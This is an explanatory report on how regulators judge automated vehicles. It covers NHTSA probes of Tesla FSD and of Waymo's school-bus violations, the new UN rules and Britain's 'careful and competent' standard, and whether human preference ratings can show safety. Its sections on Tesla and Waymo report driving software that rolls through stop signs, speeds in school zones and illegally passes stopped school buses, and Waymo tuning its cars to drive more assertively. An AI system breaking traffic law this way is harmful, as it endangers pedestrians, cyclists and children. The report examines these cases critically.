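NHTSA opened the main federal investigation nine days before Tesla released Mad Max, so the release did not trigger it, despite Jalopnik's headline. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas. The agency started with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most concerned cars that entered intersections on a red light or moved into lanes of oncoming traffic. In six of the crashes, the car had entered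 an intersection on red, in at least some cases after stopping completely. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted on the problem there.

NHTSA repeats in this document that the driver is responsible at all times, but it is investigating the software because a sudden, unexpected manoeuvre may leave the driver no time to intervene. That reasoning applies to a car that waits at a red light and then sets off. It applies less well to speeding, at least when the driver has chosen a fast profile. This may be why NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) does not name Mad Max or include speeding in the alleged defect, which covers red lights, wrong-way driving, improper lane use and railroad crossings.

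By December 3, 2025, the date of that letter, the agency had 80 reports. A count alone can't show how common violations are, so NHTSA also asked how many miles Teslas had driven each month with FSD engaged. For each crash, it requested a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation and Tesla's view on whether an attentive driver could have intervened. Failing to answer could cost the company up to $27,874 a day. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that Tesla said it had about 8,313 records to review by hand and received an extension to February 23, 2026.

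According to Sina, the case was still in preliminary evaluation, the first stage, in early September 2026 and had not led to a recall. The FSD investigation that NHTSA stepped up in March 2026 is separate and concerns crashes in glare, fog and other poor visibility.

A newer case concerns Tesla's robotaxis, which use an ADS. On October 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that they speed through active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes, and estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles. The petitioner's evidence is three videos. NHTSA has until about January 21, 2027 to grant or deny the petition, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026). Some of the vehicles are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, so for those Tesla can't argue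 that an attentive driver should have slowed down.

### Waymo's cars become more assertive

Waymo's passengers don't choose a driving profile like Mad Max, so when the company made its cars bolder, the change affected everyone who rode in them or encountered them on the street. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes how cars known in San Francisco for letting everyone else go first had begun to behave more like human drivers. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company was trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

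The examples range from bold but legal driving to apparent traffic violations. Two Waymos changed lanes at the same time in a tunnel, in front of a driver who had never seen anyone change lanes there. Another left a four-way stop with the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. A local resident heard from a friend that a Waymo had made a rolling stop, but Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully.

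Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, used to avoid them for trips downtown and was once stuck in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now thinks they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver, or perhaps better, though she sometimes notices from the back seat that a gap was very tight. Marc Schreiber was surprised when a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. He preferred the cars when they followed the law strictly.

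Their reactions differ as we would expect from the courtesy research, since the passenger gains time and the pedestrian is worse off. These are a handful of people a reporter found, so their reactions can't show what most riders or pedestrians think.

It is also unclear whether the change made the cars less safe. Waymo reported that its fleet, which had driven 100 million driverless miles, had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. Many of those miles presumably date from when the cars drove more cautiously, so the figure doesn't show how safe the new behaviour is. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, argues that driving more like humans weakens Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. That is a fair worry, but the anecdotes don't establish that the cars became less safe. Crash and near-miss rates on the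 same streets before and after the change would be much better evidence.

### The school buses

In the same months, Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Most counts of these violations come from the school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | An Atlanta television station shows a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus |
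| October 17, 2025 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| November 17, 2025 | Waymo completes a software fix |
| November 20, 2025 | The Austin district asks Waymo to stop driving during school travel hours |
| December 10, 2025 | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| December 11, 2025 | Austin's count for the school year stands at 20 |
| Mid-January 2026 | Austin's count reaches 24 |
| January 23, 2026 | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opens an investigation |
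| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles |

Waymo attributed its cars' illegal passing of school buses to a software issue that made them slow or stop and then continue (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). It filed the recall more than three weeks after installing a fix that it regarded as complete. The company believed that the updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers do, and it declined to suspend service during school hours. The school district still recorded violations in January (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

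NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs one of them. On January 12, an empty Waymo in Austin met a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out, and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth car passed before the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, followed by one more car, and there was no crash.

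Five human drivers passed the bus that morning, so Waymo's cars could be better than human drivers, as the company claims, and still pass buses illegally.

The published explanations for the school-bus failures don't involve assertive driving. Waymo blamed a software issue, and on January 12 the car had stopped correctly before a person gave it the wrong answer. The failures and the more assertive driving became news in the same months, but that isn't evidence that one caused the other.

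NHTSA's recall query will examine whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. The fix didn't end the problem, but it may still have helped, because the later period may have been longer and included more driving. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total number is hidden, so outsiders can't calculate a rate.

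Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026), which also reports six violations from schools in Atlanta. The absence of citations is encouraging, but police don't cite every violation, and the period includes the summer holidays.

### Certification first, investigation afterwards

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, while European authorities approve vehicles before sale. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla self-certified the Cybercab and began commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. The agency opened an audit the same day to consider, among other things, how far the certification relied on Tesla's own decisions that certain standards don't apply to a car without a steering wheel,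 pedals or mirrors.

The federal standards mostly cover equipment and crash protection, not how a car should behave at a stop sign. Tesla's rolling-stop report cites no standard that the cars violated. Its legal basis was that the function was a safety-related defect. NHTSA deals with most driving behaviour this way, using several kinds of file.

| NHTSA file | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defect petition | Decide whether to investigate a complaint | Tesla robotaxis in school zones |
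| Preliminary evaluation | Assess how widespread and serious a problem is | FSD traffic violations |
| Engineering analysis | Examine the problem in depth | FSD in poor visibility |
| Recall query | Check whether a recall fixed the problem | Waymo and school buses |
| Audit query | Examine a manufacturer's certification | Tesla Cybercab |

NHTSA has to complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). Manufacturers can act sooner, and in both the rolling-stop and school-bus cases the company issued the recall voluntarily. Recalls therefore happen fastest when the company agrees that it has a problem. Tesla's rolling-stop feature was available for 15 months before the company met with NHTSA about it. The NTSB, a separate agency, investigates causes and issues recommendations.

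States write traffic laws, and their police enforce them against individual violations. In September 2025, two officers in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in front of them and pulled it over. A Waymo employee apologized through the car's speaker and promised to look into it. Bindley wrote that December that California police could not cite a car without a driver, but that the law was about to change. From July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777 lets officers send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. Texas police could already act, and FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* reports citations against Waymo for passing school buses.

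A citation deals with one car on one occasion, whereas a software recall changes every car with the fault. Citations can still help a regulator find faults because they record where and when a car broke the law.

### Common, chosen and lawful

Common practice, customer choice and lawful driving are different standards. Many people roll through stop signs, and some Tesla owners chose to have their cars do it, but it was still illegal. The Waymo that passed the school bus in Austin did what most drivers there were doing, but it broke Texas law, and nobody was on board to choose the maneuver. A full stop on an empty street is lawful, but Cossette Drossler, a San Francisco resident whom Bindley interviewed, doesn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo that makes one.

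Human comparisons measure mainly the first two standards. Many annotators who roll through stop signs themselves may prefer a rolling stop to a full stop on an empty road, and a Bradley–Terry model trained on their choices would learn to reward rolling stops. Telling annotators to mark down illegal driving, as Waymo tells its raters, can prevent this.

Ludwick argues against rigid legality because the rules of the road can conflict. A driver must not cross a double yellow line but also must not obstruct traffic, and a driver behind a stopped delivery truck cannot obey both rules. Waymo's cars now cross the line to get around the truck. A car that waits indefinitely can create a hazard, since impatient drivers behind it may pull into the oncoming lane. Peng and colleagues suspected that excessive caution contributed to the many crashes in which people ran into automated test cars.

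This is a good argument for crossing the line around the truck, but it doesn't justify a rolling stop. No traffic rule requires a car to keep moving through a stop sign, and the time saved is only a convenience. The same goes for an illegal U-turn or a lane change without a signal. Speeding is a harder case, because a car that keeps to the limit while everyone else drives faster may provoke tailgating and overtaking. But higher speeds make crashes more severe, and school zones have low limits to protect children.

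Another reason to hold software to a stricter standard than people is that one flaw can affect many cars. Drossler makes rolling stops herself, but says she does so only when it's safe. She may sometimes be wrong, but her mistakes affect only one car. Tesla's function applied the same seven conditions in every car that used it, so a flaw in detecting cyclists would have caused the same mistake wherever the same circumstances arose.

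Defenders of flexible driving can answer that a written exception, unlike a person's judgment, can at least be inspected. Tesla's conditions were unusually clear, and a legislature that considered them safe could have made rolling stops legal. The weakness in Tesla's case is that the company wrote the exception and customers switched it on, while the pedestrians and cyclists whose safety depended on it had no say.

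## What regulators accept as evidence

NHTSA usually examines how a car drives after it is on the road, but European authorities need evidence before they approve a vehicle for sale. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide rules on what the manufacturer of an automated driving system has to show. A week earlier, the British government had published draft principles for deciding whether a self-driving vehicle may use public roads. Both compare the vehicle with a careful human driver, which raises the question of whether people's comparisons of drives could show that a vehicle meets that standard.

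### Two UN rules with different legal force

The forum adopted two parallel documents, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, which differ mainly in what governments must do with them.

The GTR comes under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member should start a process to adopt some or all of a GTR into its national rules, and must tell the UN forum why if it can't. The law firm Sidley's briefing, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), adds that members may keep stricter rules. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the GTR into its regulations, partly because US law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective.

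UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognize one another's approvals. If the Dutch authority approves a vehicle under the regulation, other countries that apply it should accept that approval. The regulation is not yet in force. The UN notified the member countries on July 30, 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months (United Nations, 2026). It will therefore probably take effect at the end of January 2027. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News) gives a period of about one month, which doesn't fit the treaty procedure.

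China supported both documents. According to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry on the UN vehicle regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, its representative also described a national regulation based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions. A safety file that satisfies a European authority may therefore not be enough in China.

### No unreasonable risk, and a careful driver

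The central principle of the UNECE draft global regulation is that an automated driving system (ADS) "must be free from unreasonable safety risk" and must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026).

A car has to meet both parts. It could match a careful driver overall and still have one fault that causes avoidable crashes, and an authority could call that risk unreasonable. Under the second part, a car's behavior isn't acceptable just because average drivers do the same. For example, when a Waymo illegally passed a school bus in Austin, five human drivers did the same that morning, but they weren't driving carefully, so they aren't the standard for judging the Waymo.

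Some requirements are more specific. Under the draft GTR from early 2026, as quoted by Sidley, "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the ADS must try to make it less severe. It must also comply with traffic rules and avoid unreasonable risk to its occupants and other road users (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). Under UN Regulation 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping on motorways, the system similarly "shall not endanger the safety of the vehicle occupants or any other road users" (quoted from the copy on MarkLines, an automotive information site).

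These requirements concern danger, and none specifies how quickly a car should accelerate or which of two safe gaps it should take. The GTR sets no numerical performance limits, so it contains nothing like de Winkel's thresholds for comfortable braking.

The closest thing to a legal requirement for courtesy is a paragraph in UN Regulation 185 on unreasonable disruption of traffic. In April 2026, Britain proposed an explanation of this paragraph, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Under the proposal, an automated car may join a motorway, slow for traffic lights or wait to turn, even if other road users have to adjust their speed. In the earlier merge example, a plan that makes the driver behind ease off would therefore be acceptable, while one that forces hard braking might not be. Somebody still has to decide when normal interaction becomes unreasonable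 disruption, and the judgments of drivers who have been in the car behind would be relevant evidence.

Regulators also have to decide what counts as another road user. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) records a proposal from the organization Sentient Futures to include animals. Experts replied that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to a later meeting.

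### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that drafted the UN rules, said that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria.

The manufacturer first describes where the ADS will operate, including road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic. It then makes safety claims within those limits. It might claim, for example, that the car causes no collisions when it merges onto a dry motorway at up to 110 km/h. To support that claim, it would list the hazards, such as a motorcycle hidden behind a lorry, and explain how the car deals with each.

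The evidence has to come from several kinds of test. Simulation could supply thousands of merges with different gaps and speeds. Track tests could show whether the car brakes as it does in the simulation, and road tests could show whether the simulated drivers behave like real ones. Sidley notes that manufacturers must show that their simulation tools are credible, and that authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

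Much of the research on human comparisons would have difficulty meeting this requirement, because most studies showed people replayed traffic in which nobody reacts to the ego vehicle. A manufacturer that relied on their answers would have to explain why those answers still hold when the driver behind can brake, sound the horn or close the gap.

The manufacturer must also show that its tests cover enough situations. According to another entry in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the European Commission proposed judging coverage by the operating environment, the skills tested, the types of scenario and the traffic rules involved, with none of the four being enough alone. A preference study of 10,000 merges would therefore have poor coverage despite its large sample.

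The safety management system covers the company's procedures from development to the end of the vehicle's life, with regular internal and external audits. For a planner trained on human ratings, it would make sense for these procedures to include how the company chooses and instructs its raters, and who checks a new batch of ratings before it changes how the fleet drives.

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and investigate and report safety-related events. The vehicles must also store data about these events. Monitoring can reveal problems that no test covered. For example, cameras on Austin's school buses revealed such problems with Waymo's cars.

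The lack of fixed tests allows new kinds of technology and evidence, but it also gives authorities wide discretion. Two authorities could reach opposite conclusions about the same safety case, and mutual recognition would then let a manufacturer benefit from the more lenient authority's approval. In September 2026, Britain submitted a paper identifying requirements in UN Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment, and assessments that have no matching requirement (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). A guidance document should reduce the inconsistency, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as its earliest adoption date.

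Japan has asked the UN group to consider rules for end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does the whole driving task from perception to decision. Japan's paper says it is hard to see how such a model reaches a decision, to reproduce its behaviour and to find the cause of an accident. A planner adjusted directly on preference pairs has the same problems, so an authority has to rely on tests of its behaviour.

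The motoring federation FIA calls the UN rules the beginning of a framework rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)). This is a fair description because the standard contains no numbers, so the first approvals will determine much of what it means in practice.

### Reference drivers

Manufacturers have to turn "competent and careful" into something testable. Under the draft guidance from July 2026, the phrase is a general concept, and manufacturers should explain how they apply it, taking account of national differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes two kinds of approach. One compares the ADS with a reference driver, and the other checks for behaviours that a careful driver would show. Manufacturers may combine them, and neither has priority.

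A reference driver is a mathematical model of a person driving. UN Regulation 157 already uses such models for lane keeping on motorways. Testers run the automated driving system (ADS) and the model through the same simulated emergencies, such as another vehicle cutting in or the vehicle ahead braking suddenly. The ADS should avoid any crash that the modelled driver would avoid.

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the model's settings. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h when a car moves into its lane at a steady 36 km/h, so the gap closes at 6.7 m/s. The reference driver takes some time to react, then brakes at 7.5 m/s². Once the driver brakes, the gap shrinks by another 6.7² / (2 × 7.5), or 3.0 metres, before the speeds match.

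| Reaction time | Gap lost while reacting | Gap lost while braking | Smallest gap without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s | 4.7 m | 3.0 m | 7.6 m |
| 1.2 s | 8.0 m | 3.0 m | 11.0 m |
| 1.7 s | 11.3 m | 3.0 m | 14.3 m |

If the other car cuts in 9 metres ahead, only the driver with the shortest reaction time avoids the crash. An ADS that crashes here would therefore fail if compared with that driver, but not if compared with either of the other two. The reaction time chosen for the careful driver determines how careful an ADS must be to pass, much as the assumed braking rates determine the minimum gap in RSS.

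Researchers can test a reference driver model against real people by putting it in the driver's place in recorded near misses and checking when it brakes and whether it crashes. If the model crashes where people didn't, it may be too lenient a benchmark. But this comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because people avoided crashing in every near miss by definition. A fair test would also need recordings of crashes.

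A model that only reacts also leaves out part of careful driving. A good driver who sees a lane ending ahead expects someone to merge and slows down early, which may prevent an emergency. An ADS could match the reference driver in every simulated emergency and still get into more emergencies than a careful person would.

*Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* (Dent, 2026) reports that Waymo created its own virtual driver, ReD, to help its cars avoid accidents, and likened it to a crash dummy for behaviour. Crash dummies are useful to regulators because different manufacturers test with the same standard ones. But a company that builds its own reference driver partly sets the standard it is tested against, so a regulator would need to see the driver's settings and how the company chose them.

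Human ratings and reference drivers could complement each other. Waymo's raters decide for themselves when a response is too late, and a reference driver could define that point as a specific time. Raters, in turn, can judge how the vehicle drove in the seconds before an emergency, when a careful driver would already have slowed down.

### Britain chooses "careful and competent"

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies to Great Britain. A vehicle first needs type approval, for which the government expects to use the UN regulation. It then needs authorization, which depends on whether it can drive itself safely and legally. After that, regulators monitor it on the road. When deciding whether to authorize a vehicle, the Secretary of State for Transport must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. The government published a draft of this statement in its consultation paper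 *Automated vehicles* (2026).

The Act gives the principles two aims. Authorized vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should improve road safety in Great Britain.

In their review of the law, the Law Commissions proposed three options for the safety standard: a competent and careful driver, a driver who is never at fault in an accident, and anything safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to choose. When an earlier government proposed the competent and careful standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. These were people and organizations that chose to respond, so the figures don't measure public opinion.

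Critics in the latest round called the "careful and competent" standard too low for machines that don't get tired or drunk, but the draft keeps it. The government argues that the standard is already higher than average human driving, because the average includes distracted and impaired drivers, and that nobody has defined a higher standard in measurable terms. It also expects that going beyond the UN rules would delay vehicles that could save lives. The paper has no agreed definition of "careful and competent" either, which weakens the argument about measurement.

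### How the government identified careful behaviour

When the government asked for evidence between June and September 2025, most respondents described careful driving as a set of behaviours, including smooth control, anticipating hazards, obeying the law, communicating with other road users and adapting to conditions.

The Department for Transport also commissioned research on public perceptions, in which participants at six workshops in three places discussed what they understood by "careful and competent" and whether it was a suitable standard. Support was moderate, but higher once participants understood that the standard was above that of an average driver. Participants often found the phrase ambiguous. Like the earlier respondents, they described behaviours and rarely mentioned statistics or outcomes. One suggested using the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the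 idea.

Workshops are a good way to find out what people mean by a phrase, but not to measure how many people hold a view. They also can't settle disputes about detail. Everyone in a workshop may agree that a careful driver leaves enough room for a cyclist but have quite different distances in mind. Participants in this research described good driving in words, whereas the annotators for the Reasonable Crowd chose between actual drives, which would reveal such a difference.

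A separate report by DG Cities, which the consultation paper cites, found that safety wasn't a priority for many of the people it surveyed. But raising the standard above "careful and competent" could significantly increase public support. That possible increase counts against the government's choice of the lower standard, though the government also has to weigh other things.

The government drew five themes from the responses and workshops: vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, interaction with others, and adaptability to road conditions. It turned these into principles and added two that apply particularly to automated vehicles, about operating within their limits and suiting the territory. The table lists all ten principles in shortened form, with an assessment of whether viewers could judge each from recorded drives.

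| Principle: self-driving vehicles should... | Could viewers judge it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code | Poorly. The law decides, and viewers may prefer an illegal drive |
| 2. Maintain control at all times, including driving smoothly | Partly. Harsh braking is hard to see |
| 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards | Partly. They see only the hazards in the recordings |
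| 4. Adapt to road and weather conditions | Partly. They can judge speed in fog but not tyre grip |
| 5. Behave predictably | Yes, especially people who met the vehicle on the road |
| 6. Improve road safety for all | No. This needs crash and injury data |
| 7. Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk | Partly. They can judge consideration but not crash rates |
| 8. Interact safely with emergency services | Partly, with help from the services themselves |
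| 9. Operate only within their design limits | No. Viewers don't know the limits |
| 10. Take account of the territory where they operate | Yes, if the viewers know the local roads |

In Britain's draft, the explanation of Principle 7 includes being "considerate around pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people". The UN paragraph on traffic disruption covers only part of this. The government also considered passenger wellbeing but left it to other parts of the system. Much of the research on comfort would therefore have little bearing on authorization, except where it concerns smooth driving under Principle 2.

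### From good behaviour to fewer crashes

The British approach depends on the government's belief that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers, and roads will become safer.

A driving test works reasonably well for people. A learner who drives competently for 40 minutes can probably also recognize a school bus, a flooded road or a child in a costume, because other people can. An ADS may drive just as well for 40 minutes and then misread something that no human would. Good driving on a test is therefore weaker evidence about software than about a person, so tests for software need to cover many more unusual situations.

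Some people suggested a numerical target instead, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government rejected this for now because British trials are too small, which is a reasonable concern. If careful drivers had one serious-injury crash per 10 million miles, a fleet would need about 30 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Fifty cars that each covered 40,000 miles a year would take 15 years to drive that far. Crash statistics would also arrive too late to help decide whether to authorize a new vehicle.

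The consultation paper cites outcome data from the United States, where Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. It cautions that the data cover only one operator and that other companies' vehicles, or future ones in Britain, may perform differently. The Act also requires the Secretary of State to report every year on how authorized vehicles perform, which should eventually reveal any error in the original inference.

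Authorities have begun to specify whose driving should count as careful. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the framework for examining learner drivers into a set of competencies for automated vehicles, which they plan to apply first to commercial pilot projects. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering an assessment that would benchmark automated lane keeping against a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

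This is the closest the British paper comes to accepting human judgment of driving. An examiner's marks are a form of rating, and people already trust them to decide who may drive. Examiners have known qualifications and work from published criteria. Waymo's raters also have criteria, but outsiders know very little about the raters themselves.

### Where comparisons could fit

In an application for approval, comparison data could help to define the expected behaviour, check that a metric measures what it should, or prove that the vehicle is safe. Neither the UN rules nor the British draft requires manufacturers to collect preferences for any of these purposes.

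| Use of comparisons | UN rules | British draft |
|---|---|---|
| Defining expected behaviour | Room for it, since draft guidance accepts behaviour-based approaches | Room for it, since behaviours are the basis of the principles |
| Checking a metric | Up to the manufacturer to justify in its safety case | Not mentioned |
| Proving safety | Not sufficient, since manufacturers must combine simulation, track and road evidence | Not sufficient, since the vehicle must be capable of driving safely and legally |

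The first use is the most promising, because both frameworks contain terms that need more specific definitions. A manufacturer could show cyclists cars passing at different speeds and distances, find out which passes they think are considerate, and program the car to stay within that range. The legal minimum distance would still apply even if the cyclists accepted less.

Public opinion has already been used as evidence in at least one UN discussion. Japan proposed a lamp that shows when an automated driving system is driving, and supported the proposal with surveys in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany. About 70% of respondents wanted to be able to tell automated from manual driving from outside the car. The surveys are good evidence that people want the lamp, but not that it would make roads safer, since a few drivers might use it to pick out cars that always give way.

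Britain's Principle 10 applies when someone judges a vehicle's safety by comparing it with human drivers or by using data derived from them. The data should represent similar places and circumstances, and British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. The principle clearly covers recordings of driving, and would exclude recordings of people rolling through stop signs. It is less clear whether a driver's opinion of a video counts as data derived from human drivers, but an authority would have good reason to check it against the same conditions.

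Most existing datasets would match Principle 10 poorly. The Reasonable Crowd annotators had driven in North America, and Yang's participants came from New York. The Leeds passengers and the 27 UK drivers in Ehrhardt's merging study are closer to what the principle describes, but both groups are small and both studies used simulators. None of these researchers designed their studies for British approval, and a manufacturer could recruit a better sample.

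### Checking a metric against people or against crashes

A manufacturer will grade most of its simulated drives automatically, so it has to show that the automatic grade is valid. It should check the grade against evidence that suits the claim the grade is meant to support.

A safety claim should be checked against crashes. In October 2026, the European Commission presented the UN group with research on indicators that might give early warning of danger. The researchers tested the indicators on SHRP2, a dataset of recorded American driving that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUC of 0.832. Guessing would give 0.5.

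DriveJudge reached an AUC of 0.789 for predicting whether annotators found a drive reasonable. These numbers can't rank the two methods because they measure success at different tasks. A score could agree perfectly with annotators and still fail to predict crashes if both miss the same dangers. Time to collision could predict crashes very well but be a poor measure of whether a cyclist felt intimidated.

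Human judgment is the right check on a claim that a vehicle drives considerately or predictably, because crash records don't measure those qualities. A manufacturer that measures courtesy with a formula, such as how much braking a merge causes, should show that worse scores go with more complaints from other drivers. A metric based only on who went first would have missed the unease that drivers in Scarì's study felt after merging with the automated car.

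### Why preferences can't prove safety

Serious crashes are too rare for comparisons to detect. A car that crashed once in every 10,000 merges would be very dangerous, but a study with 1,000 of its merges would contain no crash about 90% of the time. If one crash did appear and every viewer rejected it, the car's approval rate would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. A car that never crashed but braked a little roughly could easily have a lower approval rate.

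Adding more comparison pairs would help only if they included the dangerous situations, which researchers would first have to identify. Once they had, counting the crashes would be simpler than asking people about them.

A second problem is that comparisons only rank drives, while both standards set a minimum. Including a driver who already meets the standard partly solves this. A manufacturer could ask someone who qualifies under the proposed Dutch definition to drive the same simulated merges as the ADS, with other road users who react. Viewers would then compare the drives without knowing which was which. If the qualified driver's reward is fixed at zero, then zero becomes a meaningful threshold, because a positive reward means that viewers judged the planner better than a driver who meets the standard.

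The wording of the question would matter a great deal. "Which ride would you prefer?" could favour a quick, smooth merge that leaves the driver behind very little room. "Which driver was more careful?" is closer to the legal standard, and some of the people answering it should have been in the car behind. With 400 independent answers, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. If viewers picked the ADS 50% of the time, the manufacturer could say that the ADS was unlikely to be much worse than the qualified driver in this respect.

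An authority could reasonably accept such a study as part of a safety case, as long as the claim it supported was as narrow as the study. It might support the claim that drivers on British motorways find the car's merging as considerate as a highly qualified driver's. The claim that the car doesn't cause collisions while merging would need separate evidence from simulation, track tests and the road.
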